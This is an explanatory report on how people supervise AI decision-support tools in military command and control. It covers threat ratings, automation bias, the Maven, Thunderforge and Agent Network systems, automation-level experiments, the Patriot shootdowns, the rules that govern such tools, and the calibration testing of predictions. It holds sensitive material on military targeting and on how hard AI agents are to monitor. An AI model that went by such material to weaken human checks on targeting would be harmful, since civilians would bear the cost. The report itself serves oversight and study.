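# Human supervision of predictive decision-support systems in military command and control

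## Prediction tools in command and control and the people who supervise them

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority over military forces to carry out a mission. The term also covers the people, procedures, communications links and computers that the commander relies on. Staff officers in a headquarters support the commander, who is responsible for the result. They repeatedly collect reports, work out where friendly and enemy forces are, estimate what might happen next, compare plans, send out orders, and check whether events follow the plan.

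Armed forces have long used software for parts of the command-and-control loop, and some of it makes predictions. A decision-support system gives people assessments, forecasts or recommendations and leaves the decision to them, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action. Leaving the decision to people only helps if they can tell a good prediction from a bad one. A supervisor is anyone with the duty and the power to check, correct or reject the tool's output, whether at a console, on the staff or in command. Both the duty and the power are required, so an analyst who spots a mistake but has no way to stop the order is not a supervisor.

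### Four kinds of output

The most familiar output is a forecast of movement or intent, such as where a convoy will be in two hours or whether it is on its way to attack. A map may show both as the same dotted line, even though they don't deserve the same confidence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. A battalion commander, unlike a shell in flight, can still choose what to do, and CSET argues that we lack both accurate models and directly observed data for such behaviour. Better software can reduce the uncertainty about what an enemy will do but cannot eliminate it. Data about real combat are also scarce, and they are skewed by sensor locations and deliberate deception.

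A threat rating assigns a number, colour or rank to a site or to a track, which is the record of one moving object. Air-defence software typically calculates it from speed, heading, altitude, distance and identity. Part of the rating is a prediction of what the object could do and how soon. The rest is an advance judgement about how much each factor should count and which friendly assets matter most. A supervisor who sees "87" therefore has to know whether it is a chance of attack or a score for sorting the queue.

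Staffs can also run a plan through a combat model to get a simulated outcome, including losses, fuel, ammunition and time. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory that works for the US military, described connecting language models to one such model, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling. The outcome always depends on the simulation's assumptions. If the simulated enemy never withdraws, planners cannot learn from the simulation what would happen if the real enemy did, no matter how many times they run it.

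The last output is a recommended target or course of action (a candidate plan for reaching a military objective). A recommendation usually incorporates the other three outputs, often without displaying them. It is also the hardest output to evaluate afterwards. Observers can check whether a convoy reached a bridge by noon, as forecast, but a staff that follows a recommended plan does not learn how the rejected plans would have gone.

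### One aircraft, from radar to commander

In a hypothetical case, a radar at a coastal air base detects an aircraft 120 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 250 metres per second. If it holds its course and speed, it will arrive in eight minutes.

Radar produces separate detections of an aircraft, one per sweep. Software joins them into a track by predicting where the aircraft should be at the next sweep and looking for a return near that spot. The first prediction therefore happens before anyone sees a symbol on a screen. It can go wrong, for instance when two aircraft cross and the software swaps their tracks. The operator who manages tracks can split, correct or drop one.

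The next step is to identify the aircraft. The base sends an electronic challenge, which friendly military aircraft answer with a code, but it gets no reply, and the aircraft matches no filed flight plan. The identification officer can label the aircraft unknown, call it by radio, or ask a neighbouring radar site for its data. Meanwhile, the tool compares the flight path with past ones and forecasts an attack on the base. It ranks the track first among the six in the area and recommends a missile battery and a launch time. The US Air Force calls choosing the weapon "match effectors", and its planners have run trials of AI software to help operators do it, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* (2025).

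The air-defence officer can accept the recommendation, hold fire, or send a fighter to look. The commander, or whoever holds the authority to engage, can refuse. Four people can therefore stop the process, but they see different information. The track operator sees raw returns, while the commander may see "Threat 1" and a countdown, with "no reply, no flight plan, heading this way" somewhere underneath. People later in the chain have more authority but see less of the original evidence, unless the display is designed to show it to them.

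A missile at five times the speed of sound, roughly 1,500 metres per second, would cover the same distance in 80 seconds rather than eight minutes. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads US forces in the Pacific, cites this speed as the reason for more automation. In *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, Paparo (2026) called AI-enabled fire control "critical" against such weapons because it would provide engagement recommendations across several layers of defence. He was describing systems that the United States still needs to develop.

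### How far ahead, and under what conditions

The aircraft also illustrates the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches. Suppose the tool extends the track in a straight line just as the pilot begins an ordinary turn, banked at 30 degrees. The forecast position is off by about 280 metres after ten seconds and by nearly 10 kilometres after a minute. With the same tool and data, the forecast is good enough at ten seconds to keep tracking the aircraft but useless at one minute for aiming anything at it.

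Horizon is one of several conditions that affect a forecast's reliability. A prediction region is a set of situations, defined by horizon, terrain, weather, sensor or enemy behaviour, in which a tool's reliability is roughly uniform. Ten-second forecasts of airliners over open sea in clear weather might be one region, and ten-second forecasts of low-flying drones among coastal hills another. A good record in the first is no evidence of reliability in the second. CSET makes the general point that AI systems are prone to fail in settings meaningfully different from their training data. A single accuracy figure for the whole tool averages over these regions, so the officer at the console can infer very little from it about the forecast for the track on the screen.

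### Wrong data, wrong prediction, wrong use

Now suppose the aircraft is an airliner with a failed transponder, flying around a thunderstorm. The base could end up shooting at it in at least three ways.

The data may be wrong. Perhaps the airline did file a new flight plan and the base's copy is an hour old. Everything downstream can then work as designed and still produce a disaster. (Out-of-date maps seem to have been behind the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to a preliminary US assessment that Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports.)

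The tool can also make a wrong prediction from accurate data. Even when the position, speed and missing reply are all correct, it can forecast an attack because most similar flight paths in its training data came from attack exercises and few came from pilots avoiding weather.

The third way is the easiest to miss. The tool correctly ranks the track as the most dangerous of six, because the other five are even less of a threat, but the officer reads "most dangerous" as "hostile". The software has worked as it should, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem. It matters which of the three happened because different people would have to fix it: whoever maintains the flight-plan feed, whoever trains and tests the model, or whoever designs the display and trains the officers.

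Wrong use often takes the form of automation bias, which means following a tool's wrong advice or missing a problem because the tool did not report it. For example, an officer might hear the airliner's pilot explain about the storm on the emergency frequency and still accept the attack forecast. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting correct advice because it comes from a tool. After a near miss with the airliner, the same officer might dismiss the next warning, which concerns a real attack, because "the computer always does this". A general instruction to be more sceptical may reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion. The officer needs some way to tell correct warnings from false ones.

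CSET adds confirmation bias and recency bias to the list, and warns that stress can worsen the interaction between tool and user. It also describes an organisational version, in which a headquarters relies on a tool because it seems easy to use, then rushes the decisions it informs or gives them too few resources.

### From CADET to Deep Green

All four outputs have precedents in older systems. In 1996 a Pittsburgh company, the Carnegie Group, began work for the US Army on CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later also funded. A brigade's staff entered its units, the known enemy units, a digital map and the main activities of a plan. CADET broke each activity into smaller tasks, assigned units, routes and times, and estimated fuel use and losses on both sides. After adding a task, it applied rules to work out the enemy's probable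 reaction and a friendly response. DARPA's RAID programme, which started in 2004 and drew on CADET, concentrated on anticipating the enemy's moves, and the Army and the Marine Corps adopted technology from it. Deep Green, another DARPA programme from later that decade, aimed to keep simulating possible futures throughout an operation. These systems worked from units, maps and rules that people had entered by hand. Newer systems take in hundreds of live sensor feeds and use language models to read reports and draft text, so a supervisor can no longer list everything that went into an answer.

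### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the most widely used and best documented of the current tools. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have computer vision sort through drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Palantir builds the platform, which gathers intelligence feeds onto one map (179 sources at US Central Command in 2024, and more since). Vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target, and human analysts remain responsible for validating the label. A user can then select the target, see candidate aircraft or weapons in ranked order, compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result, all in one program.

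That makes recommendation, the fourth kind of output, one of Maven's fielded functions. Klare writes that commanders also have lists of targets by type, ranked by strategic importance, and can get new lists within minutes of a damage report. The ranking is a kind of threat or value rating. The evidence for forecasting intent is weaker. A former Maven technology chief said in an interview that language models can help analysts interpret what an adversary means to do, and CSIS presents this alongside a 2023 Palantir demonstration of features that were still planned at the time. As for simulated outcomes, the Pentagon was still working to add modelling and simulation to Maven in September 2026, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

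Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a specialised field, had Maven by March 2026, according to a policy memo reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The memo also made Maven a program of record, which gives it a stable line in the budget. The number of users is less certain. CSIS infers about 80,000 from a May 2025 figure of 20,000 and Palantir's claim that the total doubles every six months. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, puts the number at over 50,000 in May 2026. The testimony's figure is more reliable because it is a count rather than an extrapolation.

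The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was Maven's largest test. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Many people work in parallel, so 86 seconds is not the time anyone had to review a target. At that rate, giving each target half an hour of one person's attention would require about 21 reviewers working around the clock without a break. The trend, however, is toward smaller staffs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people where the older cell had more than 2,000. Much of the older cell's work was moving data from one system to another, which is no loss, but some of its members were presumably also in a position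 to notice mistakes.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement. That may be true, but the figures behind the claim measure speed, volume and headcount, and settling it would require an error rate.

Maven's language model is also changing. The system had used Anthropic's Claude, but in 2026 a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons led the Pentagon to order its vendors to remove the model. Anthropic challenged the order in court. Supervisors who had learned when to rely on Claude's answers will have to learn this again for its replacement.

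### Thunderforge

Public evidence links Thunderforge, a planning tool, to exercises but not to operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced the prototype in March 2025, with Scale AI leading and Anduril and Microsoft supplying parts. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025), it would first help the US commands in the Pacific and Europe draft plans and wargame alternative courses of action with AI. Bob Stephenson, an official at Indo-Pacific Command, said in May 2025 that the command was about to use it in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), he described assessing courses of action as the current use of language models there, and helping staff understand how a fight is going as something "we eventually want".

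The command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which excerpts an article from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a project still at an early stage. Several software agents, each a language-model program with its own assignment, examine a war plan from the standpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses the planners missed. The project had not yet connected them to the Pentagon's own simulations. The programme's lead, Bryce Goodman, said a language model might offer a convincing plan that, on inspection, sends a warship through Australia. A planner would catch that error, but a wrong fuel estimate or bridge load limit would be harder to notice because it would look like any other number in the plan.

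Scale AI says the design moves the operator from being "in the loop", managing one process closely, to "on the loop", judging the options the system produces. This takes the operator further from the evidence, as with the commander looking at "Threat 1". It is unclear whether Thunderforge has since gone into regular service. When Paparo listed his command's first AI prototypes in April 2026, he named a supply-planning tool and two intelligence databases, but not Thunderforge.

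### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its AI office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands, and the main contractors are Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. Agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and produce options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, an announcement from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The department promises testing throughout development and fielding, but the announcement includes no results and doesn't list any units that have the tool, so for now these are only announced functions. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, lists "predictive targeting" among the intended uses. The phrase could mean forecasting where a known missile launcher will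 drive next, or forecasting which of many buildings will turn out to be worth attacking. The first is fairly straightforward to test, while the second is harder because it is a forecast about people.

The department also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, a person gives the order, but it is unclear how much the software decides before then. A program that reduces thousands of reports to a handful of options has already determined what the commander can choose from, so a supervisor would want to see what it left out. Monitoring the agents themselves may be even harder. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the programme, speaking of the agents that many defence offices are now building, told reporters that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options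 ‘within seconds’* adds that governing them all "will be nearly impossible".

### Experiments, allies and China

Other tools are still being tested. The US Army's research laboratory took COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Officers can direct it by drawing on a shared map. The US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) calls COA-GPT an experimental platform and lists open questions, including how such software changes the responsibilities of planning staffs and what skills planners will need.

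Outside the United States, the public record is less complete. According to CSIS, NATO allies use Maven. *From Strategy to Code* (2025), published by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, held in November 2025 to find out whether teams of people and AI are workable in wargaming. Defense One cites a report by two American organisations, Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which found that Chinese companies are developing AI for decision-making and combat simulation and that some already sell to the armed forces. The sales are evidence of interest and spending, but not of which tools Chinese officers use or who, if anyone, has the power to overrule those tools.

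## Dividing the work and the authority between tool, operator and commander

Before anyone can supervise a tool, someone has to decide which steps it performs and which people keep. A headquarters that buys finished software may not notice this choice, because the designer has already made it. The choice still determines what a supervisor can see and what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

### Stages and levels of automation

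Researchers usually divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues proposed this scheme in 2000, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, applied it to military command. They call the automation of gathering and analysing "information automation", and the automation of choosing and acting "decision automation". Within each stage, the level of automation is how much of the work the software does. For the aircraft approaching the coastal air base, the extremes might look like this:

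| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | An operator steers the radar and reads the raw returns | Software points the sensors and filters the returns |
| Analysing | Software plots speed and height, and an officer judges the intent | Software forecasts an attack |
| Choosing | Software lists every battery in range | Software names one battery and a launch time |
| Acting | A crew launches by hand | Software launches unless someone stops it |

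Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a widely used ten-level scale of automation in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. The software offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person objects in time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, place human interaction with automation at levels 2 to 6. They say that too much automation makes people lose skills, lose track of the situation, and take longer to diagnose a failure and take over, while too little overloads them with routine work and makes their decisions inconsistent.

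The level of automation can differ from stage to stage. In THAAD, a US Army system that shoots down ballistic missiles, gathering information, analysing it and choosing an action are fairly highly automated, while a person controls the launch. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well that person can notice when the earlier stages have gone wrong.

### Status or recommendation

In 1990, Crocoll and Coury ran a simulated air-defence task in which participants identified targets and decided whether to engage them, with help from an aid that sometimes made mistakes. The aid gave either information about a target's status or a recommended identification. Its mistakes did more harm when it gave recommendations.

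Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman ran a fuller and more realistic experiment, published in 2007. Participants looked at a map of a simulated battlefield, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. An information aid listed possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, another showed the top three, and the last showed only the best one. The researchers set the decision aids' advice to be correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

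When the advice was correct, people chose more accurately, and their accuracy improved more with aids that narrowed the options further. Correct recommendations also made them faster. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. The result for the ranked list is surprising because people could see every option and still did badly when the ranking was wrong.

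Maven's ranked list of aircraft and weapons for a target would count as a decision aid in this experiment, even though the user sees several candidates. A threat list sorted from most to least dangerous is harder to classify. It formally belongs to the analysis stage, but for an officer with only one missile battery, ranking a threat first comes close to recommending that the officer engage it.

The drop in accuracy was also larger when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%. People have reason to keep checking an aid that makes two errors in every five recommendations, but they can fall out of the habit when it makes only one. Parasuraman and colleagues call this a paradox of decision automation, in which a more reliable but still imperfect aid makes uncritical reliance more likely. A supplier that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% improves the tool but may make the remaining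 errors harder for its users to catch.

### Why a wrong recommendation costs more

According to Parasuraman and colleagues, an information aid shows the raw data without rating the options, so users have to rate them themselves. When the aid makes an error, they already have their own judgement to compare it with. A decision aid supplies the ratings, so users may not form that judgement, and they may also stop looking for options the aid has not listed.

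In the airliner case, suppose the screen shows that the aircraft has not replied, has no flight plan and changed course at the edge of a thunderstorm. The officer has to interpret those facts, including the storm, which could explain the change of course. If the screen instead shows "Engage, Battery 2", the officer can act without interpreting them. The right option may be to call the pilot on the emergency frequency, which a tool that pairs targets with weapons would not list.

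There is still a good case for recommendations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officers given a recommendation choose correctly 95% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. With an information aid, they choose correctly 85% of the time when the tool's analysis is right and 75% when it is wrong. If the tool is right in 80 cases out of 100, officers make 84 correct choices with recommendations and 83 with information. Recommendations produce more correct choices on average if the tool is right more than about 78% of the time.

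However, 12 of the 16 wrong choices made with recommendations come in cases where the tool was wrong, which are the cases the supervisor was there to catch. With information alone, only 5 of the 17 wrong choices come in such cases. Whether the higher average accuracy justifies using recommendations depends on the consequences of those 12 errors. An error in routing a supply convoy may delay it by a few hours, while an error in an engagement near a civil air corridor could result in an airliner being shot down.

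Short decision times are the other argument for recommendations. An officer with eight minutes can read the evidence and form a view, but one with 80 seconds and no recommendation may have to guess, or may not decide at all. Reliability and available time both vary between prediction regions, so the tool does not need a single level of automation. It could recommend a battery for fast missiles over open sea but show only the evidence when a slow aircraft is near an airway.

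Parasuraman and colleagues advise high automation for gathering and analysing information, but only a "moderate" level for high-risk decisions unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The experiments fit the advice on gathering and analysis well, but the advice on decisions is less secure, because in Rovira's study even the mildest decision aid, the ranked list, carried the same kind of penalty as the stronger aids. A moderate level of automation may not help much by itself if the tool still ranks the options.

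### How far the laboratory results reach

According to a broader claim, the "lumberjack effect", more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the claim on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of the results, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) and with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over by hand (−0.34).

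Six of the experiments compared aids that stopped at analysis with aids that also chose an action. Their figures were +0.68 and −0.90, which suggests that the step from analysing to choosing is the dangerous one. But the −0.90 is weak evidence, because only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments also used students as participants. A breakdown also differs from bad advice, because an officer whose screen goes dark at least knows that the tool has stopped working.

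Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models can predict performance in complex work at all. They studied professional crews in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room and found no such trade-off. On their measure, the crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues answered that a valve in the simulated plant failed but the support software never did, and that good software would be expected to help with a valve failure. They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, but they accepted that whether the effect holds in real workplaces is still an open question.

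For a military staff, the two targeting experiments are probably the better guide, because they tested what people do with wrong advice. But they are only two simulations, and neither shows how an experienced crew behaves after months with the same tool, when its members may have learned its weak spots or stopped looking for them. As a partial remedy, slides hosted by NASA suggest making the automation more transparent so that people stay aware of the situation. At the coastal air base, this could mean listing the missing reply, the absent flight plan and the storm next to the recommended battery.

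### Approval, veto and the right to change the mode

If the operator does not respond, a system at level 5 of the ten-level scale holds fire because it needs approval, while a system at level 6 launches because the operator has not vetoed it.

The Patriot air-defence system has both modes. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado, and on 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Cummings and colleagues write that crews typically left Patriot in its automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject a launch, and they link the shootdowns to problems in that mode. Patriot radars operating near one another were known to produce false targets, and 15 seconds was too short to identify these or to ask another unit whether an aircraft was friendly. After its investigations, the US Army acknowledged that its procedures for the automatic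 mode were unclear, and one of its assessments described soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

Whoever put the battery in automatic mode had therefore made much of the decision to fire before any aircraft appeared. Choosing the mode is a commander's decision, so it makes sense to name who may change it and state the conditions for changing it back. Otherwise the battery tends to stay in whatever mode the last crew left it in.

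Approval is also a weaker check when one person supervises too many things at once. In Cummings and Guerlain's simulation of future Tomahawk cruise missiles, the missiles flew themselves and operators only had to supervise and redirect them. Operators performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The figure of 16 would not transfer directly to reviewing targets, but the result shows that removing the manual work does not remove the limit on how many things one person can supervise.

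Cummings and Bruni showed military personnel two displays for assigning missiles to missions. The first gave full details with little filtering, and users found it too much work. The second gave a graphical summary and used a search algorithm to narrow the options, and users felt that it left out details they needed to understand the problem. The results were preliminary, but any designer who shortens a target file for a busy commander also has to balance the commander's workload against the risk of leaving out needed details.

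Parasuraman and colleagues favour letting the division of work shift during an operation, for example by giving the software more to do when a critical event occurs or an operator's performance drops. Critics object that this makes the system less predictable. Cummings and colleagues add that, when they wrote, readings of an operator's physical state were too noisy to trigger such shifts in operational use. If the software raises its own level of automation whenever the operator is overloaded, it also takes on more authority over the decision when the operator is least able to notice. Operators who deliberately change the level themselves at least know how the work is divided.

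### Rules that reach decision support

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the most general legal duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. An officer has the same duty whether the target comes from Maven or from an analyst. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The treaty does not set a minimum review time per target, and what counts as "feasible" is open to dispute when software proposes targets faster than people can check them.

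The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy also covers decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. Under the declaration, these states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

The best-known American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, is narrower. Reissued in January 2023, it requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires commanders and operators to use them with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". On that wording, fire-control software built into a missile battery would presumably count as part of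 a weapon, while a headquarters tool that ranks targets would not. If a staff followed a bad recommendation from such a tool and sent a piloted aircraft with an ordinary bomb, the directive's rules on autonomy would not apply.

The directive is also under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed the human judgement of commanders and operators. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement appears to have been published.

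Congress has considered going further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require the systems it covers to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The draft assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

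The bill would apply to decision support as well as weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the text does not say what that judgement would involve, and that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. The record-keeping requirement may prove more useful than the phrase about judgement, because an inspector can check whether a record exists.

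The UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons deals only with weapons. Drafts before the group have called for measures to reduce automation bias among operators, but a state could carry out every such measure for its autonomous weapons without changing how its headquarters use a targeting tool. An Australian Army article on The Cove describes three different policy formulas for AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. For decision support, most of the binding obligations come from that law.

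### Control over each step, or command by intent

Much of the debate about these rules has used another phrase, "meaningful human control". The idea is that a person should have enough information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be their own. The phrase has no agreed definition, and Just Security lists it alongside "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as competing terms for the extent of human agency over weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN group has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

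Hepworth and colleagues think "meaningful human control" sets the wrong aim because, they argue, it assumes machines with little autonomy and supervisors who manage every step. Most Western armed forces say they lead people through mission command, in which the commander states an operation's purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this approach to machines under the name "meaningful human command".

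At the coastal air base, direct control would require an officer to approve each engagement. Under command by intent, the commander might order that the runway stay open, that nothing in the civil air corridor be engaged without visual identification, and that the last four missiles be kept in reserve. The tool would then plan within those limits. With six tracks and 80 seconds, this works much better than six separate approvals. But the commander has to decide before knowing the facts of any particular case, so the rule would not protect an airliner that leaves the corridor to avoid a storm.

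Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand why the commander gave an order, can see when events have made it pointless, and answer for the result. Software has these qualities only in part. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, marking several principles of mission command "Yes and No" when they ask whether a machine can meet them. Command by intent therefore looks reasonable where a commander can write down the limits fully and test whether the tool stays within them. It is a poor fit for forecasting enemy intent, because the important exceptions there are usually ones nobody wrote down.

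Other critics think the debate puts too much weight on the person at the end of the process. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) writes that putting a human in the loop "is not a solution", because people defer to machines and confusing displays mislead them. She would redesign the whole process for selecting targets. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under a 2022 plan, and Crootof says it eliminated those positions under Hegseth. Her article is a polemic, but the point about staffing is practical, because a duty to verify targets has little effect if the people who would verify them are gone.

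The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons raised the question of whether a supplier may restrict how armed forces use its product. Crootof writes that the company told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by labelling Claude a supply-chain risk. She defends the company as a contractor warning that its product was unfit for the purpose, against the objection that civilians should not tell the military what to do. She also argues that private companies should not have to be the safeguard. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have stopped Claude from proposing military targets for an officer to approve.

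## Testing where the predictions can be relied on

An officer can learn little about the case on the screen from the tool's overall accuracy, so testers need to find out how often the tool has been right in similar cases. Before the tool goes into use, they compare its predictions with what happened, separately for each prediction region, and run enough trials in each region to rule out luck.

### Checking a stated probability

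A prediction is calibrated if its stated probability matches how often the predicted thing happens. One forecast cannot show this. If a tool gives a 70% chance that a convoy will cross a bridge by noon and the convoy turns back, the forecast may still have been a good one. Testers therefore collect many forecasts, group them by stated probability, and count how often the event happened in each group. Here is an invented record of 300 convoy forecasts:

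| Stated probability | Forecasts | Convoys that crossed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 50% | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| 80% | 100 | 61 | 61% |

The tool does well in the first two groups and is overconfident in the last. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall in the last group, because a group of 100 would usually contain between 72 and 88 crossings if the true rate were 80%. Six crossings in a group of only ten forecasts would be almost the same rate, but would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

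A calibrated tool can still be useless. Suppose 10 of every 100 unidentified aircraft turn out to be hostile. A tool that gives every aircraft a 10% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the officer distinguish between them. A second tool gives ten aircraft a 70% chance, and seven of those are hostile. It gives the other 90 a chance of about 3%, and three of those are hostile. This tool is also calibrated, and the ten aircraft it rates as high risk include most of the hostile ones. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The first tool scores 0.09 and the second scores 0.05.

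Testing a prediction requires a stated event and a known outcome. Nobody can check a threat rating of "87" until someone specifies what it predicts. Acting on a forecast can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. If a fighter escorts an aircraft away from the base, no one learns whether the aircraft would have attacked. Much of the usable record for forecasts of intent therefore comes from exercises, where the organisers know what the "enemy" intended because they wrote the script.

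The wording on the display can help users remember where a probability came from. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare two ways of presenting the same number. One display shows a 90% chance of an uprising, while the other shows that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second. Including the number of cases would improve it further, since 90% could mean 9 out of 10 or 900 out of 1,000.

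### Why one overall score misleads

Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time in open country, where 80% of its cases occur, and 45% of the time in wooded hills, where the rest occur. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%. That figure is too low for open country and far too high for the hills, where the tool does worse than chance if it is choosing between two equally likely answers.

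The overall score also changes with the mix of cases. If the fighting moves and half the cases come from the hills, the same software's accuracy drops to 70%. A supplier that tests with only one hill case in twenty can truthfully report 92.5%.

A calibration check can also miss the problem. If this tool attaches "85%" to every prediction, it passes because 85% of its predictions come true, even though it is badly overconfident in the hills. Testers therefore have to repeat the check within each region.

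They also have to decide what the regions are. They can draw candidates from the physics of the sensor and the record of past mistakes, such as range, cloud, terrain, radar type and the target's behaviour. But five conditions with three levels each make 243 combinations. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how software testers usually handle so many combinations. They test one representative of each class of similar inputs, concentrate on the edges between classes, or choose combinations that cover the interactions among a few conditions at a time. Eleven well-chosen combinations out of the 243 are enough to include every pair of levels. This is an efficient way to find where a tool breaks, but it doesn't measure how often it breaks, and it can miss a fault that appears only when cloud, hills and a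 low-flying drone coincide.

### Maven's published accuracy

In figures reported in 2024, the accuracy of the Maven Smart System's image recognition varied greatly with conditions. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, but its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. If such conditions had made up a fifth of the test, and Maven had scored 30% in them, it would have scored about 67.5% in the rest. The actual share does not appear to be public. A supervisor deciding whether to overrule Maven in bad weather would also want to know how well analysts do in the same weather.

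In a 2017 trial in the Middle East, software analyzing video from a small ScanEagle drone identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time after a few days. According to UAS Vision, that rose to about 80% after just over a week and several software updates, which suggests that an accuracy figure can go out of date within days. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, that early detections in drone footage from Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The Somalia and ScanEagle figures can't be compared directly to show a trend because the places, cameras, objects and software all differed.

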